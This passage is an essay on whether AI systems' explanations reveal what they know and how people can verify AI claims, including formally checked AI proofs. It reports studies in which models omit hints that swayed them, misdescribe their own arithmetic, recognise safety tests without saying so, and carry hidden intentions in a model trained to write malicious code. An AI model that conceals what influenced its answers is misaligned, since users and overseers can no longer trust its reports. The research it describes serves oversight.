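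Mazes are also unusually easy to check. Everyone knows that a path may not go through a wall, but the visitor doesn't know which features show that a mushroom is inedible. A valid route through a maze proves that an exit is correct, but even in a maze, a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove the exit is wrong, because another route may lead there.

Accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong can still be reasonable. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. The person should accept the AI's answers, even though she will occasionally accept a wrong one. In their experiment, Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of the answers wrong, so trusting all of them was a poor strategy. Trusting every answer from a more reliable system could be a good strategy, but because of the system's record, not because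 users can judge its explanations.

### Training and follow-up questions

Someone who favours asking for explanations can reply that listeners could learn to grade them, or could question the source until its ignorance showed. There is little direct evidence on whether training helps. The students in the introductory neuroscience class still found bad explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes the effect as occurring in people without advanced training, which suggests that enough training removes it, but people with that much training in a field are no longer novices in it.

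Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried to force people to think harder about an AI's suggestions, using measures such as a compulsory wait. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, so they became more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart.

Some evidence suggests that follow-up questions help. In two of the five tests where Fok and Weld think explanations worked, the explanations were interactive. But they warn that interactive explanations take more time and effort and can strengthen people's biases. Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners could reply to everything their partner said, and typically did so about six times, but still could not tell who was making things up. They weren't told to test their partner, though, so a determined questioner might do better.

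A good first answer may also discourage listeners from asking the questions that would reveal its flaws. Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to ask a follow-up question when Theta's answer came with an explanation, sources or both. The illusion of explanatory depth would have the same effect, since people who think they understand have no reason to ask.

The choice of question also matters. If the visitor keeps asking the lecturer "Why?", he will mostly hear further esoteric claims. He could instead ask which visible feature of the mushroom shows that it is poisonous, and then look for it. Similarly, the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real would have learned more by asking where to find them and then looking for them.

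Even then, the source has some control over what the listener checks. Spending one minute on each of the AI's 37 claims would take more than twice as long as the conversation, so a listener would probably check only a few easy ones, and the source can make sure those are true. If the lecturer says the mushroom is poisonous because it has a ring around its stem, the visitor can see the ring at once but still has to take the lecturer's word that a ring means poison.

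## Whether an AI system's explanation shows what it knows

If an AI system learned to explain separately from learning to do the work, its explanations would be weak evidence that it can do the work, even to a listener who could grade them perfectly. People usually learn the two together. A medical student has to defend her diagnoses to senior doctors, and she draws on the same lectures and patients to make and defend them, so a good explanation from her is some evidence that she can diagnose. A language model learns to explain largely by predicting human-written text, which includes many explanations. That training does not force the model's explanation of an answer to match how it reached the answer.

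Researchers have found cases where a model answers correctly but gives a false account of how it reached the answer, and cases where a model explains an idea correctly but then fails to apply it.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable approximation of it that divides its activity into "features", many of which represent something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They traced how these features influenced one another to produce an answer, then suppressed some of them in the original model to see whether its answer changed as they expected.

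Given 36 + 59, the model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "a sum near 92". The other used only the last digits, going from "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to "a sum ending in 5". The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when they traced the answer in this longer exchange, they found the same two processes as before. The explanation was partly right, since the model had memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, as people do. However, it got the tens digit by estimating the whole sum, not by carrying.

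The model's skill at addition extended beyond explicit sums. The same last-digit feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960 (1959 + 36 = 1995). When the researchers swapped it for the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998. Hills counts applying an idea to new cases as one mark of understanding, and this model could do that with addition while misdescribing how it added. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models also use a method that no school teaches. Those models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices.

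Some of a model's explanations do match what happened inside it. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and asked a language model which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision, and explained that her symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Internal features for pre-eclampsia had become active before the model answered, although nobody had mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

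We can't infer from these examples how often self-reports are faithful, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

### Hints that models do not mention

Testing a model's self-reports from outside takes far less work than looking inside it. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, the hint had presumably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the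 hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of candour.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which developers release for others to run, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. One kind only moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, and it rarely changed the models' answers. The other five were written statements, and with these the models switched to the hinted answer in about a third of runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that in 69.7 per cent of these cases the written reasoning relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the models tested, and was not noticeably higher for bigger models.

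Young also scored the same cases by searching for telltale words such as "professor" and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
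| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two columns differ most for the professor. The models probably mentioned him nearly every time, but often gave other reasons for the answer, as if his opinion had made no difference. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on what the reader needs to know. For example, a family doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and add that a specialist suspects lupus. The model answers lupus and lists the symptoms that fit. If it would have answered differently without the specialist's opinion, the doctor would be wrong to treat its answer as a second opinion, just as the visitor is wrong to count the grandson's agreement with the forager as independent evidence.

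The first row may understate how often models disclose the hint's influence. Models sometimes change an answer for no particular reason, and if the hint didn't cause the change, there is no influence to disclose. Moving the target to the top of the list shifted 186 answers out of nearly 6,000. If 186 of the shifts in the first row were also unrelated to the hint, and the models didn't mention the hint in those cases, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50 per cent.

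The difference between Chen's 25 per cent and Young's 70 also doesn't show that models became more honest in a year. For DeepSeek R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39 per cent and Young reported 74.8. Young suggests that his figure was higher because his hints were more explicit and his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may also have changed.

Most users read only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and zero. Young thinks that the models suppress what they have recognised, but they may have left out the hint simply because he had told them to select exactly one answer.

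Planted hints reveal only the influences that an experimenter thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. For example, it might agree that one river is longer than another, and also that the second is longer than the first. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but they still did it.

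Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and see whether its final answer changes. If the answer changes, the model was using what it had written. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tried this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. A model may therefore rely on its written reasoning for some kinds of problems but not others.

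### What a model can put into words

A source may leave something out of an explanation because it can't put it into words, like the forager, or because it chooses not to, like a dishonest witness. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which helps to distinguish these cases in a model. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the pattern of internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce each word or word-piece in its vocabulary, now or later, on average over a thousand sample texts. It identifies ideas that the model is ready to mention if they become relevant.

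Most of the model's activity lay outside these patterns. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers blocked the patterns, Claude could still chat fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost its more complex reasoning. The model could also use the same pattern for different tasks. Once the pattern for France was active, the model could use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. So models may be able to report on some of their deliberate reasoning while having no access to their more automatic work. Adding two-digit numbers might be part of that automatic work, but the finding about addition came from an older model studied with different tools.

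A model can have an idea ready to mention and still leave it out. In some safety tests, the lens found words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the test, although its output didn't show this. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick". Training models to be more candid might reduce these omissions, but it couldn't help a model report something that it has no way of putting into words. In that case, the training might only teach the model to make up more convincing explanations.

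One experiment in the same work suggests that models do not learn to talk and to act entirely separately, because changing what a model was disposed to say apparently changed what it did. The researchers trained the model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new patterns mostly undid the improvement. The researchers studied their own company's models with a lens they describe as approximate, so it would be good for outsiders to repeat the experiment.

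### Good definitions and bad examples

Models can also explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognised this when asked. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* names this kind of failure after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

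The definition of potemkin understanding starts from why exams work on people. *X* is the set of all possible definitions and examples of a concept, good and bad. An interpretation *f* labels each member of *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and his definition will reveal the mistake. An examiner can therefore pick a small set of questions *S*, called a keystone, such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not on all of *X*. If models can do this, passing an exam written for people doesn't show that they understand the subject.

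The researchers used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40 per cent of the time at producing examples of it, 40 per cent at editing examples, and about 28 per cent at recognising them. The researchers report the last figure as 0.55 because they double the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

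*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, fairly objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. Another fair objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues never gave the tasks to people, so there is no human failure rate for comparison. The post also objects to the doubling of failure rates, but it wrongly halves all three. Only the rate for recognising examples was doubled, so the models did fail 40 per cent of the time at producing and editing them.

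More importantly for judging a source by its explanations, the study doesn't compare concepts that the models defined well with concepts that they defined badly, so it can't show whether a good definition is a sign of competence. Only about 13 of the models' 224 definitions were wrong, and the reported failure rates cover only the concepts that they defined correctly. The models may have done even worse on the other 13 or so, in which case a good definition would be a useful sign after all. But when nearly every definition is good, a good one doesn't help much in predicting which concepts a model will be able to use.

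All seven models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so these rates may no longer apply. Even within the study, newer reasoning models contradicted themselves less. When asked to judge an example it had just produced, GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent for o3-mini. DeepSeek R1 was also very consistent, but it made more mistakes in editing examples than DeepSeek's ordinary model.

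The gap has not obviously closed since then. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models have good knowledge of programmers' terms and can detect when a definition belongs to another context, but can't reliably tell a correct definition from a subtly wrong one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists potemkin understanding as a sign that models understand some things only shallowly. It also describes an older weakness that was narrower than it looked. Models that learned in training who a celebrity's parent is often couldn't name the celebrity when given the parent. They reversed such facts easily when both names were in the prompt, so the fault was in how they had stored the facts rather than in their logic.

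### Good advice for the wrong reason

A newer experiment, Camilo Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared explanations and actions directly, using models from late 2025. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to improve two kinds of program step by step. At each step, the model received some measurements, gave a possible reason the program was being held back, and chose a change. He counted an action as successful if the program improved, and an explanation as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted.

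In the first task, the model adjusted how a compiler turned code into instructions for a processor. Its changes helped 72 per cent of the time, but its explanations were correct only 41 per cent of the time. For one program, it proposed a change meant to reduce how often the processor fetched data from slower memory. The program became about 1 per cent faster, but the number of fetches hardly changed. In the second task, the model adjusted the settings used to train a small neural network. Its explanations were correct 90 per cent of the time, but its changes helped only 60 per cent of the time. In one case, it correctly diagnosed unstable training but chose a remedy that made the network's errors 52 per cent worse.

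Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to the model having much better information about what was going wrong inside the neural network than inside the processor. When it lacked that information, it relied on rules of thumb from its training, which often worked for reasons it could not identify. He admits that the tasks also differed in other ways, such as one having 12 possible changes and the other 24. His test of explanations is also rough, because a measurement can change for reasons unrelated to the one the model gave.

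He concludes that good explanation and successful action can be inversely related. The averages don't show this, because they don't indicate whether the correct explanations came with the successful changes. The compiler's figures of 72 and 41 per cent, for example, could occur with either a positive or an inverse relation.

| How correct explanations and successful changes might overlap | Success after a correct explanation | Success after an incorrect one |
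|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 100% | 53% |
| Only by chance | 72% | 72% |
| As little as possible | 32% | 100% |

If the first row is true, a programmer should pay close attention to the model's explanations. If the second is true, she should ignore them, and if the third is true, she should prefer changes that the model explains badly. To find out which row is true, an experimenter would have to count how often right and wrong changes come with right and wrong explanations.

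Letting the models reason for longer reduced the rate of mismatches between explanation and outcome from 50 to 20 per cent, but it did not produce faster programs. The ordinary setting achieved the biggest improvement in speed, so someone who chose a model by how well its explanations matched its results would have picked the worse optimiser.

### What an unfaithful explanation is good for

How much these failures matter depends on what the listener wants. Someone who wants a reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95 can use Claude's account of carrying the 1. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone who follows it will see that the answer must be 95, even though the model reached the answer another way. An argument is as strong as its premises and logic, regardless of who offers it or how they thought of it. But the listener has to be able to follow it, and a visitor hearing about gills and toxins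 mostly cannot.

An auditor might ask a bank's AI system whether it takes account of applicants' sex. An unfaithful answer is worse than none, because if the system reports that it considered only income and debts, she may stop looking. She can't tell whether a particular report is faithful, but a measured disclosure rate lets her estimate how likely it is that a decision was affected when the system discloses nothing. Suppose that an improper influence affects a third of decisions, and that the system never reports the influence when it is absent. If the system discloses the influence in 70 per cent of the decisions it affects, a decision without a disclosure still has about a 13 per cent chance of being affected. If it discloses the influence in only 25 per cent of them, that chance is about 27 per cent, little better than the original third. She would do better to change the applicant's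 sex on the form and see whether the decision changes.

A patient who takes a clear explanation as a sign that a system knows medicine is relying on a correlation that a hospital could measure. Suppose specialists grade the explanations for 200 of the system's past diagnoses without knowing which diagnoses were right. They call 100 of the explanations good, and 90 of those diagnoses are right, compared with 60 of the other 100. A diagnosis with a good explanation would then have a 90 per cent chance of being right, compared with 75 per cent for the system's diagnoses overall, whether or not the explanation described how the system reached the diagnosis. The result would hold only for that version of the system, that kind of case and graders with that level of skill.

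### Learning from a machine that cannot explain itself

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It outputs moves without explaining them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of its knowledge.

Researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity on lines of play it preferred with its activity on lines it had considered and rejected, and treated each pattern that consistently separated the two as a candidate concept. They dropped candidates that a weaker version of the program couldn't learn from example positions, and those that seemed to be present already in games between people. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions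 of the same kind, and tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The researchers also took AlphaZero's move as the right answer. That is reasonable given its strength, but a player could have scored better just by learning what kind of move it tends to choose. The researchers kept only concepts that a student program could learn, so their success doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn.

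Even so, the experiment shows that an explanation needn't come from the source. Biederman and Shiffrar did much the same for Carlson by drawing the two shapes he had been responding to. Nobody drew or described the concepts for the grandmasters, who learned from solved examples, as chick sexers do. Schut and colleagues also judged their teaching by whether the pupils solved new positions, which is a more reliable test than whether a listener feels he has understood.

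### Whether people get an easier test

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. We let a judge explain a sentencing decision by giving her reasons in ordinary language, without asking how her brain arrived at it, and we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In their view, an algorithm's explanation should only have to meet the standard we accept from people, which doesn't require revealing its inner workings.

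The usual complaint about AI self-reports, that they don't faithfully describe how the system reached its answer, also applies to people. Shoppers and students often misreport what influenced them, and few adults could say how they know that 6 and 9 make 15. If an explanation of one's own thinking had to be faithful to be worth hearing, most human explanations would fail too.

We can apply one standard to people and machines and still give their explanations different weight. A teacher who has seen hundreds of students knows roughly how often those who can define a Nash equilibrium can also find one. He has no such experience with language models, and his experience with students may mislead him, because models go wrong in ways that his students don't. Asking for a measured correlation between a model's explanations and its results applies the same standard, because teachers already have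 this kind of evidence about students.

Chacón Sartori adds that experts and models are opaque in opposite ways. A craftsman who can't explain why he strikes the chisel where he does knows that he can't, and his customers can tell from his silence. A language model explains itself fluently even when its explanation has nothing to do with why it succeeds. On this view, the forager is easier to deal with than a chatbot that sorts mushrooms equally well, because nobody will mistake "They look wrong" for a real explanation.

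Another reply is that one model may advise millions of people, so a hidden influence on it does more damage than the same influence on one judge. That is a good reason to examine models more thoroughly, though not necessarily by asking them to explain themselves. Young could put the same 498 questions to a model repeatedly, with and without a professor's opinion, whereas a judge would notice the repetition. We can reasonably ask for more evidence about machines partly because it is much easier to get. Zerilli and his colleagues could still object if a hospital rejected a more accurate system because it explained itself less well than its doctors do, when nobody had checked whether the doctors' own explanations were faithful.

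Researchers could settle part of this dispute by giving Young's questions and hints to people. If students who switched to the professor's answer admitted it 95 per cent of the time, the problem with self-reports would be specific to models. If they admitted it half the time, as the models did, there would be little reason to trust a student's account of her reasoning more than a model's.

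## Whether a claim can be checked without being understood

Suppose a woman who cannot tell red from green has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims they differ in colour. She knows nothing about his record, and he cannot explain colour in a way that would let her see the difference. She can still test him. She tosses a coin out of his sight to decide whether she will swap the balls. She then shows him a ball in each hand, puts her hands behind her back, and swaps the balls or leaves them as they were. Finally, she brings them out again and asks whether she swapped them.

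If the balls differ in colour, he will be right every time. If they are identical, he can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Even if she first gave his claim only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, 20 right answers should leave her with odds of about 1,050 to 1 in its favour, though she still doesn't know which ball is red or what colour is.

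Computer scientists call this kind of test an interactive proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, as László Babai did independently. A prover, who may be far more capable than the verifier and may be lying, answers questions that the verifier chooses partly at random. A good test has two properties:

- completeness, which means that if the claim is true, an honest prover will very probably convince the verifier;
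- soundness, which means that if the claim is false, no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing her.

The friend's 20 answers are a kind of track record, but they bear directly on the claim in question. The tester knows the right answer to each question because she did the swapping, whereas Goldman's novice has to wait for the eclipse to learn whether the prediction was right.

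But the test proves slightly less than the friend claimed. He could pass by looking for a scratch on one ball, so she needs some other assurance that the balls differ only in colour. If the forager passed the same test with two mushrooms, the visitor would learn that she can tell them apart, but not which one is safe to eat.

Interactive proofs can establish much more than that two balls differ. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on others' work from the previous few months, proved that a verifier with little time can check any claim that a computer could settle using a modest amount of memory, even if that would take longer than the age of the universe. One such claim is that a given player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. But the problem must have exact rules, and nobody has found such a test for whether a mushroom is edible. The prover must also be able to work out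 the answers.

### Proofs that nobody can read through

Checking a mathematical claim can be much easier than finding out that it is true. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding those two numbers had taken him years, but anyone who can do long multiplication can check the result without knowing how he found them.

For a long time, the only way to check most proofs was to follow the argument. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. No human could fully check the proof by hand. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing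 that none of these arrangements could occur in such a counterexample.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He thought a proof had always been something a mathematician could survey from beginning to end. Here, mathematicians were relying on a report that a machine had run a program and produced a certain output, which is the result of an experiment.

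Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian mathematician, Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts writing that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. His reputation is so great that other Martians accept these results, under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form and is more respectable only because we have good evidence that computers are reliable. On this view, a novice who accepts the theorem is still relying on a track record, in this case the computer's.

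Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being able to survey a proof helps us check it but isn't part of what makes it a proof. That seems right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko's point about the evidence still stands, because anyone who cannot survey the proof has to trust whatever checked it. People can, however, reduce how much they have to trust. In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished a version of the four-colour proof in which a program called Coq could check every step. Mathematicians then no longer had to trust Appel and Haken's program, or the long part of the argument that people had checked by hand. They only had to trust Coq, whose core is small and has checked many other proofs.

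In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem reflected a desire to understand the proof as well as to know the result. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. In his view, mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and a proof is one way of doing so. Someone who agrees with him can accept a theorem as true on the strength of a computer-assisted proof and still think that most of the mathematicians' work remains.

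### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, mathematicians had to decide how to treat a much more important result that they could check but not follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each solution.

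OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations do not always stay smooth. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can produce a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until its speed grows without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, found the proof in 88 hours. The company published it as a 166-page paper, along with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

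A proof in Lean starts with a formal statement of the theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms by permitted rules. A person can leave a gap by marking a step as unfinished or adding an axiom, but others can easily search for both. Whoever runs the check doesn't need to know any fluid dynamics. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anybody can therefore check the mathematics without taking OpenAI's word for it.

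The model had been training only since 28 August, so it had almost no track record, and the paper was nearly unreadable. Yet within two weeks, few mathematicians believed the proof was wrong, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University attributed this to the Lean code, which compiled as it should. So in at least one field, people can reasonably believe a surprising claim without relying on a track record or an explanation.

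Until recently, such checks took too much work for this to matter often. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses a 2005 rule of thumb that putting one page of an undergraduate textbook into formal language takes 40 hours. It assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which would bring the whole paper to 132,800 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the work would take one person more than three years. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, finished the work in 17 hours.

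Mathematicians complained that they learned very little from the proof. Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, and that it would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. James Maynard of Oxford said the goal had always been to gain the understanding behind the answer as well as the answer itself. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University hopes that a better understanding of the equations would give mathematicians new tools for studying complicated flows, and so perhaps better models of turbulence. The answer "no" alone provides neither that understanding nor those tools. Engineers can't even use it to decide whether to worry about a wing, since no real fluid moves infinitely fast.

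Thurston would have predicted this, but the complaint is about bad writing as well as machines. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) notes that the 166 pages are prose, which people can read in principle, unlike the Lean code, and asks who will read them. Somebody probably will, because the Lean check gives experts reason to think they won't find a fatal mistake after reading 140 pages.

### A certificate for a different proof

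*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that the Lean check did not also certify the original paper. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it revises its code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure rewards the system for keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

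They give a small example that is easy to follow. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

This is true because the left-hand side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that instead used (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the false proof was sound.

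The differences in the Navier–Stokes case are subtler. One lemma in the paper concerns a function *F* and a second function, *N*⁻¹*F*, whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*. The lemma limits how large the second function and its first *m* derivatives can be. In the paper, the limit depends on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*:

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄.

The closest result in the Lean code is weaker than the paper's because it requires more derivatives, *m* + 5. The two arguments differ where each has to show that an infinite sum is finite, a step for which the Lean version uses an extra derivative. They also differ in showing that two solutions must coincide, where the paper and the code obtain different bounds on a quantity involving pressure, by different methods.

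Bastounis and colleagues argue that the code gives no assurance that the paper is free of mistakes, though they do not claim that it contains one. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In the same article, OpenAI replies that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

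If so, somebody who only wants to know whether the equations can break down has nothing to worry about. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper might build on the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives because she has heard that a computer verified the proof. The computer verified only the weaker version, so she has to check that page by hand.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Resolving the ambiguities in such texts can be harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop, and which no program can solve in all cases. But the theorem is about all possible texts, including ones deliberately made difficult, and it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing one paper with one body of code. Bastounis and colleagues did this for two passages, with help from GPT-6 Astra in finding the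 differences, though they call the work delicate and very slow.

### Whether the theorem is the one announced

Even a perfect check of a formal proof doesn't guarantee that the formal statement means what people think. For instance, Lean's main library defines division by zero to give zero, which is convenient for programmers and leads to no contradiction. Lean therefore accepts "1/0 = 0" as a theorem, which someone who didn't know the convention would misread.

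Formal statements of famous problems can be wrong too. In January 2026, someone claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem using a formal statement from a public collection. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026), Tomas Skrivan said he remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated and full of problems, and that he thought the statement was wrong. A valid proof of a wrong statement would pass every check Lean's kernel makes.

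OpenAI's next large claim depended mostly on this question. Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, makes very accurate predictions, but mathematicians had never shown that it has a consistent foundation. Another of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory exists, in an exact sense, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence only. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the company as saying that its models had produced the written proof on 9 September and that it had waited for the Lean version, which was finished on 16 October.

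The company did not publish the proof at first. It gave the material to a group of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, and asked them to organise the effort to understand it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". For about two weeks, outsiders could not check the proof themselves and could only judge the source by its reputation.

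The physicists accepted the result on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. On 25 November, they released everything else they held, marked as unassessed.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof then passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind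 the construction, a fault that no proof checker would detect.

Some critics think the theorem is still too weak. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, argues that OpenAI has proved only "weak existence". It quotes the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes weak existence as a solution unless the solver also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Jaffe is also one of the five physicists who accepted the proof, and Witten called it a very important milestone. The critics and these physicists disagree about what has been proved, though none of them disputes that the million lines of code are valid. A novice cannot settle that disagreement by running the code again.

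The novice therefore still needs experts he can trust, but they only have to agree about the definitions and the final statement, not about the 1,147 pages of argument.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

Experts had agreed on what the Riemann Hypothesis states before the proof appeared. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the points at which a certain function equals zero, apart from some that mathematicians already understand, lie on a single line. If true, the hypothesis tells us a great deal about how prime numbers are spread among the other whole numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

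A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library, certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions that it met:

- the formal statement is correct, since it was already in Mathlib and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it;
- the code compiles without errors, as dozens of people had found;
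- the code proves that exact statement, which two independent tools confirmed;
- the proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

The other checkers matter for the reason Goldman gave about agreement among experts. If the kernel has a bug, rerunning it will reproduce the bug. Different people wrote the other checkers in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to all have the same bug. But they confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement. They would all have accepted the proof even if that statement had not expressed the intended claim.

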